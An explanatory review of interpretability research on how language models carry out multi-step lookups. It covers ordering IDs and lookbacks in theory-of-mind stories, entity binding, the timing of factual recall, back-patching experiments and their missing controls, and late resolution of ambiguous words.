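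### Two characters and two drinks

The CausalToM dataset consists of short stories built from templates. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The right answer is "coffee".

"ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. According to the instructions at the top of the prompt, characters know only what they did or could observe, and the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The model should therefore answer "unknown" if the question is about Carla and the bottle. In the classic tests of theory of mind, a character believes something that is no longer true. Nobody in the restaurant has such a false belief, so the task is mostly to match a character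 and a container to a drink.

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on these stories, with and without sentences about who can see whom. Only three models got more than 80% right in both cases. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without such sentences and 92% with them, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% and 31%.

A person could answer the question about Carla with a single lookup, by finding the sentence that mentions her and the cup. Llama-3-70B takes more steps, and the last one depends on the results of the earlier ones.

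### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

The model's intermediate results are ordering IDs, which mark whether something is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. An ordering ID doesn't depend on the word, so Carla would be the first character if the story began with her.

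The model uses these IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It has three parts.

- The address is a copy of some reference information, such as an ordering ID, stored at an earlier token.
- The payload is the content stored at the same token, which the model may need later.
- The pointer is a second copy of the reference information, held at a later token that needs the payload.

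An attention head forms a query from the pointer at the later token and a matching key from the address at the earlier token. Because the two match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later token.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process a story before the question appears. Labelling each token once takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question.

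### From Carla to coffee

For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps in Llama-3-70B are as follows.

| Layers | Tokens | What they hold or do |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | names and containers in the story | hold their own ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | "beer" and "coffee" | hold the IDs of their character and container, and their own ID |
| by 34 | final position | receives the IDs of Carla and the cup through the question, and uses them to find "second drink" |
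| 34–52 | final position | holds "second drink" but not yet the word |
| 52–56 | final position | uses "second drink" to fetch "coffee" |

The final position attends to the token "coffee" twice. The first time, in what Prakash and colleagues call the binding lookback, it retrieves only the drink's place in the sequence. The second time, in the answer lookback, it retrieves the word itself.

In one of their tests of the first lookback, they copied the states of the names and containers from a story with these in the opposite order. This should change the address and the pointer together, so the two should still match and the answer should stay the same, which is roughly what they found. They then repeated the copying while holding the states at the two drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change. The model now gave the other drink, as long as they copied the states in layers 20 to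 34.

In another test, they left the names unchanged and swapped the order information at the drinks. They ran the story with its two sentences reversed, then copied the states at "beer" and "coffee" from that run into the same words in the original run. The model again gave the other drink, most reliably when they copied the states in layers 33 to 38. The upper limit is puzzling because the answer lookback still has to find a drink by its place in the order at layer 52, so on this account the swap should keep working until then.

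### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

The most convincing test concerns the final position between layers 34 and 52. Prakash and colleagues used two prompts that ask the same question about Carla and the cup. In the original, Bob comes first with his beer, then Carla with her coffee. In the other, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob's drink is also different. They copied the model's state at the final colon of the second prompt into its run on the original. The result of this copying depends on what the state contains.

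| If the copied state holds | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| the word "tea" | tea |
| only the request, "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| a pointer to the first drink | beer |

When the researchers copied the state at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both prompts, and the second prompt doesn't mention beer, so the copied state must have directed the later layers to the first drink in the original story. Above layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the final position held the word. The answers changed in the same way when they copied only a small part of the vector, chosen in advance as the part that carries the pointer or the word.

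This meets the main requirement for a counterexample to early aggregation, because changing an intermediate result at the final position changes what the model reads afterwards. It also answers a common objection to patching experiments, that a late fetch might only repeat an earlier one. If the final position had already held the word in a usable form at layer 45, copying its state would have produced "tea".

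However, the task doesn't require two lookups. By layer 38, the token "coffee" carries the IDs of Carla and the cup along with the word itself, so a single lookup could retrieve the word directly. The task also doesn't require the 18 layers that this model takes between finding the pointer and using it.

### When one character can see the other

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Bob then knows that the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it. To answer a question about Bob and the cup, the model has to find out whom Bob can see and use what that person knows.

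Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for stories that state who can see whom. The model would create a visibility ID at the sentence with that information, leave one copy there as an address and pass another to later tokens as a pointer. To test this, they took a prompt in which the character can't see the other's actions and copied in the model's internal states from a prompt in which the character can. They then checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

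| Tokens whose states they copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| the visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| the question and "Answer:" | above 31 |
| both | 10 and above |

From layer 24 to layer 31, copying either group of tokens alone is not enough. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the address and the pointer, since copying one group changes only the address and copying the other does the reverse. The lookback would therefore take place in these layers, just before the drink is fixed at the final position at about layer 34.

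This evidence is weaker than that for the answer lookback. Because of the causal mask, the two groups together include every token that could carry the visibility information, so copying both should work under almost any explanation. The gap between layers 23 and 31 could also arise if the information moved in stages, with part of it still at the sentence and part already at the question. A test like the one with beer, in which a wrongly matched pointer produces a specific and unexpected answer, would distinguish this from a lookback.

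The payload of this lookback is also uncertain. When Prakash and colleagues stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the model often failed, which suggests that the model uses the visibility sentence to collect information about the observed person. They think this information is the person's ordering ID, but with only two characters, they can't distinguish the ID from other information that identifies the same person.

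### Other models and other stories

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds, but don't show whether its mistakes come from a failed lookback or an earlier error, such as an ordering ID that never reaches the drink.

The stories also come from just four templates. To test less uniform text, Prakash and colleagues repeated some experiments on BigToM, a collection of stories that includes false beliefs. The final position held a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the ranges for the restaurant stories. When they copied the pointer between two unrelated stories, the model gave the drink or object at the corresponding place in the order, so the pointer is less likely to be just a token number. However, the pointer occupied different parts of the vector in the two datasets,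 so the model doesn't seem to use one general code for "first" and "second".

Prakash and colleagues also repeated the CausalToM experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, with 80 samples each, and reported the same mechanism in both. For these models they copied only whole vectors, which shows where the information is but not which part of the vector carries it.

All three models could still answer questions about stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks when no character could see another. Patching experiments on Qwen2.5-14B indicated the same two lookbacks as before. None of the models could answer reliably when the story also stated who could see whom. Finding out which lookup fails in these visibility stories would be useful, because they come closest to requiring one lookup to finish before the next begins.

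### Tags that hold a pair together

Ordering IDs belong to a longer line of work on binding, the question of how a model keeps Carla connected to coffee and Bob to beer. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In their notation, the states at the two tokens are

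$$Z_E = \Gamma_E(e, k), \qquad Z_A = \Gamma_A(a, k)$$

where $e$ is an entity such as Carla, $a$ is an attribute such as coffee, and $k$ is the tag they share. The functions $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ combine a word with its tag, approximately by adding two vectors. If this is right, exchanging the positions of two states shouldn't change which attribute the model assigns to which entity, because each state takes its tag along.

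Binding IDs only have to match, whereas ordering IDs also record which pair came first. The two ideas are compatible if the model assigns IDs by order and then stores them in the vectors, so that the IDs no longer depend on where the tokens are.

Order becomes unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied prompts with up to 20 groups of linked items and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. In the paper's example, the first prompt has a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Tim. In the second prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. Copying the model's state at the final position from the second prompt into the first can lead to three different answers.

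| Kind of pointer | What it refers to | Answer after copying |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the second pair | jam |
| lexical | whatever belongs with Ann | ale |
| reflexive | the token "pie" itself | pie |

With 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. Lexical and reflexive pointers compensated for this. A simple formula combining all three pointers matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

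The restaurant stories have only two or three groups, so they fall in the range where position works well. In a story with twenty customers, the result would probably be much less clear. The test with beer also distinguishes the three pointers, because a lexical pointer would have led to coffee, and a reflexive pointer to tea would have found no tea in the original story.

The kind of pointer affects whether a late fetch counts as late rereading. A lexical pointer contains only a name that was in the question from the start, like the variable name in the small Python circuit, so the final position may not have worked anything out before it uses the name. A positional pointer requires an earlier lookup to find Ann's place in the list. A reflexive pointer also requires an earlier lookup, as in the question "Who loves pie?" Because "pie" comes after "Ann" in the context sentence, the causal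 mask prevents "Ann" from receiving anything about pie. The token "pie" instead stores a pointer back to "Ann". The question's tokens retrieve that pointer from "pie", and the final position uses it to find the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also showed that such a pointer differs from the answer. They copied the final position's state from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into one that didn't mention cod. When they did this at the last layer before the fetch, the model didn't answer "cod", because the pointer matched nothing in the new prompt, but it did when they copied the state one layer later, after the fetch.

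### Boxes whose contents change

In the restaurant story, each drink stays where it is. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies what happens when objects move between boxes. The prompt puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then gives an instruction to swap the items in the first two boxes and ends with a question about what Box R contains. Answering takes two hops, from Box R to Box S and from Box S to the sock.

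The model could do all this before the question, because the swap instruction comes after the contents and its tokens could retrieve the rabbit and the sock and record the new arrangement. Oh and Demberg found that Gemma-2-9B does most of this work only once it reaches the question. The sock's first mention in the prompt directly affects the answer in the later layers, while information about the boxes travels through the swap instruction and the question. They also found that copying the state at the full stop after the swap had a smaller effect than copying the state at the end of the prompt. That comparison is less informative, because the state at the end of the prompt eventually contains the answer regardless of when the model works out the swap.

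Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. With only 38 of its 672 heads active, the model still picked the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of heads determines where the model reads. When they changed only where these heads attended, using a prompt with the boxes in reverse order, the score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control where the boxes kept their places but the objects were new, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26, so the heads carry a location and hardly any of the object's content.

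Another test changed the tag in the query at the final position. In Gemma-2-9B, this moved the heads' main attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. Changing the keys to match cancelled most of the effect. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, changing the query had little effect, and changing the keys had more. The evidence that a result at the final position directs the second hop is therefore much stronger for Gemma-2-9B than for the Llama models.

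Models don't have to process other changes of state in sequence. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B stories with instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token. A probe for the contents of the box the model was asked about was right nearly 90% of the time, but probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. The box's earlier contents didn't appear in lower layers than its final contents, although they would be expected to if the model applied the instructions one by one. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel once it has identified the relevant box.

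The instructions name the objects, as in moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1, so the model can find every object mentioned with Box 1 without first working out what Box 0 contained. This shortcut isn't available for a swap, which names only the boxes. Even where the shortcut is available, it can cause mistakes, because the model marks a removed object with a tag that suppresses it throughout the story. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, then confirmed that the model makes them.

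### How late the fetch comes

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the prompt's hidden states partway through the model and concluded that the last 30% to 50% of layers can do without the context. Llama-3-70B does this task's fetch between layers 52 and 56, at 65% to 70% of its depth. Replacing the restaurant story's hidden states at layer 40 would therefore leave the final position with a pointer to the second drink but nothing to look up. So the 50% claim fails on this task, while the 30% claim barely holds, since the last 30% of layers begin at layer 57.

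In a task with pictures, the answer appears in even later layers. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape. They asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. They then copied the model's internal state at the final colon between runs with different pictures and questions, chosen so that the output letter would show what the state contained. Copying changed almost nothing up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29 it transferred a pointer to a panel, and from layer 30 onward it transferred the letter itself in at least 95% of cases.

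| Model | Layers | Final position holds a pointer | Final position holds the answer from | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, stories | 80 | 34–52 | layer 56 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, lists of linked items | 26 | 16–18 | layer 19 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, panels | 36 | 23–29 | layer 30 | 83% |

If the picture counts as context, the Qwen3-VL-8B result also contradicts the 30% version. The swapped boxes are evidence against it too, though less precise. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, Oh and Demberg list eleven heads that retrieve the object, seven in layers 21 to 27 and four in layers 38 to 40.

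Gandikota and colleagues also found that the model works out the pointer before the final position. A few heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word "star" in the question with the right panel, and a second group, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carries the result to the colon. When the researchers blocked the second group from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads. An experiment that swaps the intermediate result only at the final position, and only in lower layers, would miss this pointer.

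These results fit better with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's gentler intervention, which froze the earlier tokens' states at the middle layer. In Llama-3-70B, "coffee" has both its word and its tags by layer 38, so freezing the story tokens' states at layer 40 would probably do little harm.

The lateness probably has little to do with beliefs, since Qwen3-8B also copies words late when a question requires only one lookup. But copying late leaves few layers for another hop. If the question asked which country Carla's drink comes from, Llama-3-70B would have only 24 layers left to recall the answer after fetching "coffee".

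## Second facts stored in the weights, and the back-patching test

A model that has to name the country Carla's drink comes from needs a fact that the story doesn't contain. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to get both facts from the weights, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he was married to Yoko Ono. If the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layers 5 to 10 and the model identifies Lennon in layer 15, it has already passed the layers that could supply the answer.

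Biran and colleagues argue that this is a common reason for two-hop failures. Their best-known evidence is that back-patching can correct 32% to 66% of a model's wrong answers, but that figure is not straightforward to interpret.

### Where Lennon and Ono become readable

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose well-documented entities as bridges and joined a fact that leads to each bridge with a fact that starts from it.

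A model can sometimes complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon, so each model was also tested on two shortened versions of each query. If it answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it may simply be naming a famous spouse. If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it may link the song directly to Ono. Every query that a model answered correctly in either shortened form was dropped, which left 70,334 to 74,056 queries per model.

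These filters can miss a direct link that only the full wording triggers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter rule that excludes queries whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. That rule would almost certainly exclude the query about "Imagine".

Biran and colleagues then compared two sets of queries for each of six models. In the correct set, the model gets both the first hop and the full query right. In the failed set, it gets each hop right on its own but the full query wrong. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the model could name Lennon from its state at "Imagine", and the first at which it could name Ono from its state at the final "is". The percentages in the table show how often Patchscopes found the name at any layer.

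| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine", correct set | Bridge at "Imagine", failed set | Answer at "is", correct set | Answer at "is", failed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 9.1 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) | 17.5 (47%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 7.4 (48%) | 16.9 (71%) | 16.9 (33%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 11.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) | 17.2 (40%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 29.2 (57%) | 30.7 (86%) | 35.9 (50%) |
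| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 4.9 (78%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (65%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 6.3 (61%) | 13.5 (77%) | 17.2 (52%) |

In every row, the bridge becomes readable before the answer does, which fits a model that makes the two lookups in order. The evidence that failures come from a late bridge is weaker. In failed queries, the bridge appears three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 layers later in LLaMA 2 7B, and it appears slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

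The model may also compute less at the final position than this account suggests. "Imagine" comes after both "spouse" and "performer", so the causal mask allows the model to complete both lookups at "Imagine" and pass on the answer. In three of the six models, the answer becomes readable at "is" earlier, on average, than the bridge does. Those averages cover different subsets of queries, but they give little reason to think that the model always moves Lennon to the final position and then looks up his wife there.

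### From "Imagine" to the end of the prompt

To check that information moves between the two positions, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time. They also searched for the bridge in the final position's states and in what each sublayer adds to them. At least one of these tests detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correct queries. On average, they first detected it about a third of the way through the layers, at layers 10 to 15 in the smaller models and layer 29 in LLaMA 3 70B.

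The paper reports only this combined figure, so we can't tell how often the knockout alone changed the answer. Blocking "Imagine" would also disrupt a direct link from the song to Ono. In five of the six models, the transfer seems to come earlier in failed queries, as if the bridge had reached the final position before it was ready. But for failed queries, the researchers counted any change in the generated text as a sign of transfer, a much looser criterion than losing a correct answer.

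A transfer this early is compatible with early aggregation. The final position could collect the necessary information from "Imagine" in the lower half of the model, and the weights in higher layers could then perform the second lookup. In layers 20 to 33 of the smaller models, the MLP sublayers push the predicted word to the top more often than the attention sublayers do. However, Patchscopes can usually read the answer in much earlier layers, so the MLPs may be strengthening an answer that is already present.

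*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found a later transfer in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. When asked for the capital of a given city's country, the model was right 98% of the time. Copying in the final position's state from another run changed at most 5% of the answers up to layer 20 and all of them at layer 24. The final position must therefore have read something decisive from the prompt between those layers. It might have read the country and then recalled the capital, or the capital might already have been present at an earlier token. Either way, information that reaches the final position in the last third of the layers can still produce a correct answer, at least for facts as familiar as capitals.

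### Sending a state back down

If the bridge arrives after the layers that could use it, running those layers again might let the model succeed. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. For example, they reran a query, replacing the state at layer 5 with the state from layer 20 of the first run. They repeated this for other pairs of layers, separately at "Imagine" and at "is". The table shows the share of failed queries that at least one pair of layers corrected.

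| Model | Back-patching at "Imagine" | Back-patching at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at "Imagine" worked best from low source layers, around where the model resolves the first hop. At "is", it worked best from high source layers into low target layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that the extra layers give the model time to finish and let it access facts that only the lower layers store.

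The models' success rates don't follow the delays in the earlier table. Pythia 6.9B has the highest success rate at "Imagine", although the bridge appears there slightly earlier in its failed queries than in its correct ones. LLaMA 3 8B has the longest delay and one of the lowest success rates. Averages over six models are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but something other than a late bridge probably contributes to many of these corrections.

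From the state at "is", Patchscopes could produce the right answer in 33% to 65% of failed queries, close to the 36% to 62% that back-patching corrected at the same position. The paper doesn't report how far the two sets of queries overlap. Patchscopes doesn't give the model access to "Imagine", so if the two methods succeed on the same queries, many of those states already contain the answer, or enough to recall it without the original prompt. The model could then be failing to select an answer it has nearly reached.

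### Up to 496 chances to be right

A 32-layer model has $32 \times 31 / 2 = 496$ pairs in which the target is below the source, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Biran and colleagues don't specify whether they tried all of them. If each of 496 pairs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, the share of queries corrected by at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

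Real pairs aren't independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the calculation overestimates the effect of luck. The number of pairs also can't explain why Pythia 6.9B does better at "Imagine" than a model with six times as many pairs. But the calculation shows that the success rate over all pairs can be high even when the rate for each pair is very low.

A model that knows both facts may already rank Ono second or third among its candidates, so any disturbance that lowers the top candidate could correct the answer without a blind guess. Replacing a state in a low layer changes more of the later computation, so disturbances would succeed mainly at low target layers, as back-patching does.

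The paper reports that back-patching kept all previously correct queries correct, but under the same rule this means only that for each query, at least one layer pair left the answer correct. The paper reports no control patch, such as inserting random vectors of the same magnitude over the same pairs or copying a state from a query about another singer. In the second case, if the copied state carries the bridge, the model should name the other singer's spouse.

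*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) gives some idea of how often a control might succeed. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems with written steps, then copied single states from those solutions into a run in which the model was told to give only the answer. At least one copy led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, although only about 20% to 31% of copies worked, depending on the layers. When they replaced successful copies with random vectors of the same magnitude, 20.7% still worked.

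That control used 100 problems with about 65,000 successful copies, or roughly 650 per problem. If a fifth of these also work with random vectors, a random control would probably "solve" most of the problems under the any-patch rule. Success is easier in this setting than on a two-hop query, since the model could write up to 400 tokens after the patch, and a random vector may have just made it start writing out its steps. Still, the result shows why the back-patching test needs a control that goes through the same search.

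The gains are much smaller when the pair of layers is fixed in advance. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 in LLaMA 2 7B. A trained classifier was meant to choose the positions, but it chose nearly all of them. On 1,024 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, the score rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The net gain was about 6% of the questions it had missed, against 42% for the same model when success with any pair of layers counted. The comparison is rough, because some of the missed MuSiQue questions may involve facts the model never knew.

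*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched the image tokens of models that process pictures, using one setting per task, and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. To control for the extra computation, it also back-patched text versions of the same tasks. The gains on text were smaller in about 79% of cases and at least as large in the rest, so extra computation can help by itself. The best pair of layers may also differ from question to question. For ambiguous words, *Racing Thoughts* (2024) reported a gain of over 30% from searching for a pair for each question, and no single pair matched it.

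The Patchscopes paper had already tested a similar repair. It split questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script" by hand, copied the state at the end of the company's description into the last token of "The current CEO of", and let the model continue from there. Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA, then answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, up from 19.6%. As in back-patching, a question counted as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer. The answer could also appear anywhere in the next 20 tokens, so the model could have written the bridge first.

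### Answers that become readable before bridges

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that the lookups happen in order. They applied Patchscopes to two- to four-hop MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B or Llama 3 8B answered correctly. For each question, they compared the layer where the first bridge becomes readable at the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine") with the layer where the answer becomes readable at the end of the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

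| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

On four-hop questions, the answer usually becomes readable before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related entities at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in the upper layers selects among them. In the running example, "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" together might make Ono a likely candidate before the model has identified Lennon.

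On this account, back-patching works because a state from an upper layer strengthens a weak recall of the answer in the lower layers, and the state need not supply a bridge entity that was resolved too late. Liu and colleagues offer this as a reinterpretation and report no back-patching experiment. Swapping in another singer's state could help distinguish the two accounts, since there is no reason to expect a state that only strengthens the recall of Ono to produce the other singer's spouse.

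The evidence for inversion has its own weakness. It relies on the earliest layer at which Patchscopes produces the right name, so one lucky output in a low layer is enough to make a name seem to appear early. Such luck is fairly likely when the answer is a country or a large city. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and repeated the analysis with only the outputs most similar to the question. On four-hop questions, the answer then appeared just 0.2 layers before the first bridge under one filter and 0.8 layers before it under another. In GPT-J, the answer appeared later than the first bridge on average for every number of hops.

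They also tested whether the early recall matters by replacing single states with states from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, early states at the end of the prompt had a larger effect than early states at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the states at the end mattered much less. The clearest inversion therefore comes from Llama 3 8B, where early recall at the end of the prompt seems to have little influence. We can't safely assume a strict order of lookups for long questions, but most of the evidence on two-hop questions still indicates that the bridge comes first.

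### Why upper layers don't learn the second lookup

A model may store the fact that Lennon was married to Ono but be unable to use it in its upper layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 95% of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only by themselves.

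Each question lists an entity and two relations, as in "Imagine, performer, spouse". Because "spouse" comes after "performer", the model can't use it when processing "performer". The model can identify Lennon at that token, but it can combine him with the second relation only at the last token.

The standard model learned to answer new combinations of facts that it had already used in two-hop questions. Later in training, it also improved on questions whose first fact it had seen only in isolation. But when it had seen the second fact only in isolation, it stayed near chance however long it trained.

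Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to how the model learns single facts. When it reads "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers already find Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output word. The upper layers therefore aren't trained to find Lennon's spouse from an internal representation of Lennon. They need to do this in a two-hop question, where Lennon becomes clearly readable only around layer 5. They learn to do it for facts that serve as the second hop in training questions, but this doesn't generalize to other facts.

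To test this explanation, they continued training only the upper layers on the 2,000 facts, supplying each fact as internal states instead of words. Performance on the failing questions improved substantially, although the extra training contained no two-hop questions. This improvement is better evidence than their observation that the upper layers change states almost linearly on single facts and less linearly on two-hop questions. A two-hop question should involve more computation in those layers whatever causes the failures.

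They also trained a looped version, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so any facts stored in the lower layers are available again higher up. The table compares the standard model with looped ones, the last of which was trained on sentences based on Wikidata.

| First fact seen in training | Second fact seen in training | Standard model | Looped, invented facts | Looped, sentences |
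|---|---|---|---|---|
| in two-hop questions | in two-hop questions | near-perfect | 100% | 100% |
| only by itself | in two-hop questions | partial improvement | 97% | 98% |
| in two-hop questions | only by itself | near chance | 97% | 79% |
| only by itself | only by itself | near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping also changes how the model represents the bridge. In the standard model, the bridge's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the same entity's layer-1 state when its name appears in the prompt. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. A lower layer in a standard model may therefore be unable to recognise an entity from a higher layer's state. If large models have this problem to some degree, it could help explain why back-patching works only for some pairs of layers.

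Looping also helps with longer chains of stored facts. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), one training method produced a model that could solve longer chains with each additional loop, reaching 25 hops at the tenth loop. Back attention also gives a model a second chance at a lookup, by giving lower layers access to states from higher ones.

An eight-layer model trained on random facts is far simpler than LLaMA 3, whose training data contains well-known facts in many kinds of sentence. LLaMA 3 probably learns some of these facts in its upper layers as well. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* gives some support for this. Models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one.

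### When both facts are in the prompt

When the facts are stated in the prompt, as in the Ann and Bea example, attention can reach them at every layer, so a shortage of stored facts in the upper layers can't explain a failure.

The upper layers must still be able to follow a link, but one general matching operation can work for every name, whereas those layers may have to learn stored facts one by one. This may be why a thousand training prompts were enough for Llama 2 7B to follow links among distractors, while training on 273,600 two-hop questions did not help with the 2,000 facts that Zhang and colleagues had left out of those questions.

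Models can still fail to link two facts when every layer has access to both. Most of the models that Allen-Zhu trained failed to link two birth-year facts in the same prompt. The results were similar with other wordings, answer formats and kinds of fact, and with several designs that combine attention with recurrent layers. The models that failed seem to lack the linking operation or to use it unreliably.

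Back-patching would be easier to interpret on prompts of this kind. Suppose it corrected an answer about Ann's boss's boss, with the pair of layers chosen in advance and a random vector as a control. The name "Cy" could then only have come from the prompt. Blocking attention to the facts during the second run would show whether the repeated layers retrieved the name from the prompt or the copied state already contained it.

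## Ambiguous words that are resolved too late

Many ordinary words need interpretation, unlike a name such as "Bea" in a prompt about invented people. Suppose a model is told that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and is then asked, "Can he make an ATM transaction?" The answer should be no, but the model may say yes because it has taken the bank for a financial one. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun trace such errors to the order in which computations happen across the model's layers.

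Answering correctly takes two steps. First, the model has to use "fishing", which appears earlier in the sentence, to represent "bank" as the side of a river at the token "bank". Then it has to move that meaning to the tokens of the question. In the Ann and Bea example, the model needs the intermediate result to locate the next relevant sentence. Here it can locate the token "bank" without resolving the word's meaning, but it has to retrieve information from that token after the meaning is resolved.

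### Two processes, side by side

In computing, a race condition is a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Lepori and colleagues propose that something similar can occur in language models. The model interprets "bank" and answers the question in parallel as it moves through its layers, so it may need the meaning of "bank" for the answer before that meaning has been resolved.

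- The question's tokens read the ambiguous word in a critical window of layers. If later layers refine the word further, this no longer reaches the answer.
- The model makes these errors when it hasn't finished interpreting the word by the time the window closes.

Suppose the question's tokens attend to "bank" in layers 10 to 18 of a 42-layer model. If "bank" is resolved to a riverbank by layer 12, they have six more layers to pick up that meaning. If it is resolved only at layer 22, they have already received a mixture of two meanings, and "ATM" favours the wrong one. The state at "bank" is correct from then on, but the answer no longer depends on it.

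The first part could be true without the second. A model might interpret "bank" correctly and still answer yes because banks and ATMs often appear together in text. The two parts can also be tested separately. If there is a critical window, blocking attention from the question to "bank" should hurt performance within that window and have very little effect in the layers above it. If unfinished interpretation causes the errors, supplying the finished interpretation before the end of the window should correct them.

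### Moving the meaning down

Lepori and colleagues report both correlational and causal evidence, and they suggest ways to correct the errors while the model is running. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the main observation. In Gemma-2-9B, Patchscopes showed a mixture of the two meanings at the word "bank" in the lower layers and the riverbank meaning in the deeper layers. Mozer is an author of both papers, so the second isn't independent support.

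So the model takes several layers to interpret the word, presumably even in questions it gets right. The observation therefore supports the second part of the hypothesis only if the model resolves the word at a later layer in the questions it gets wrong.

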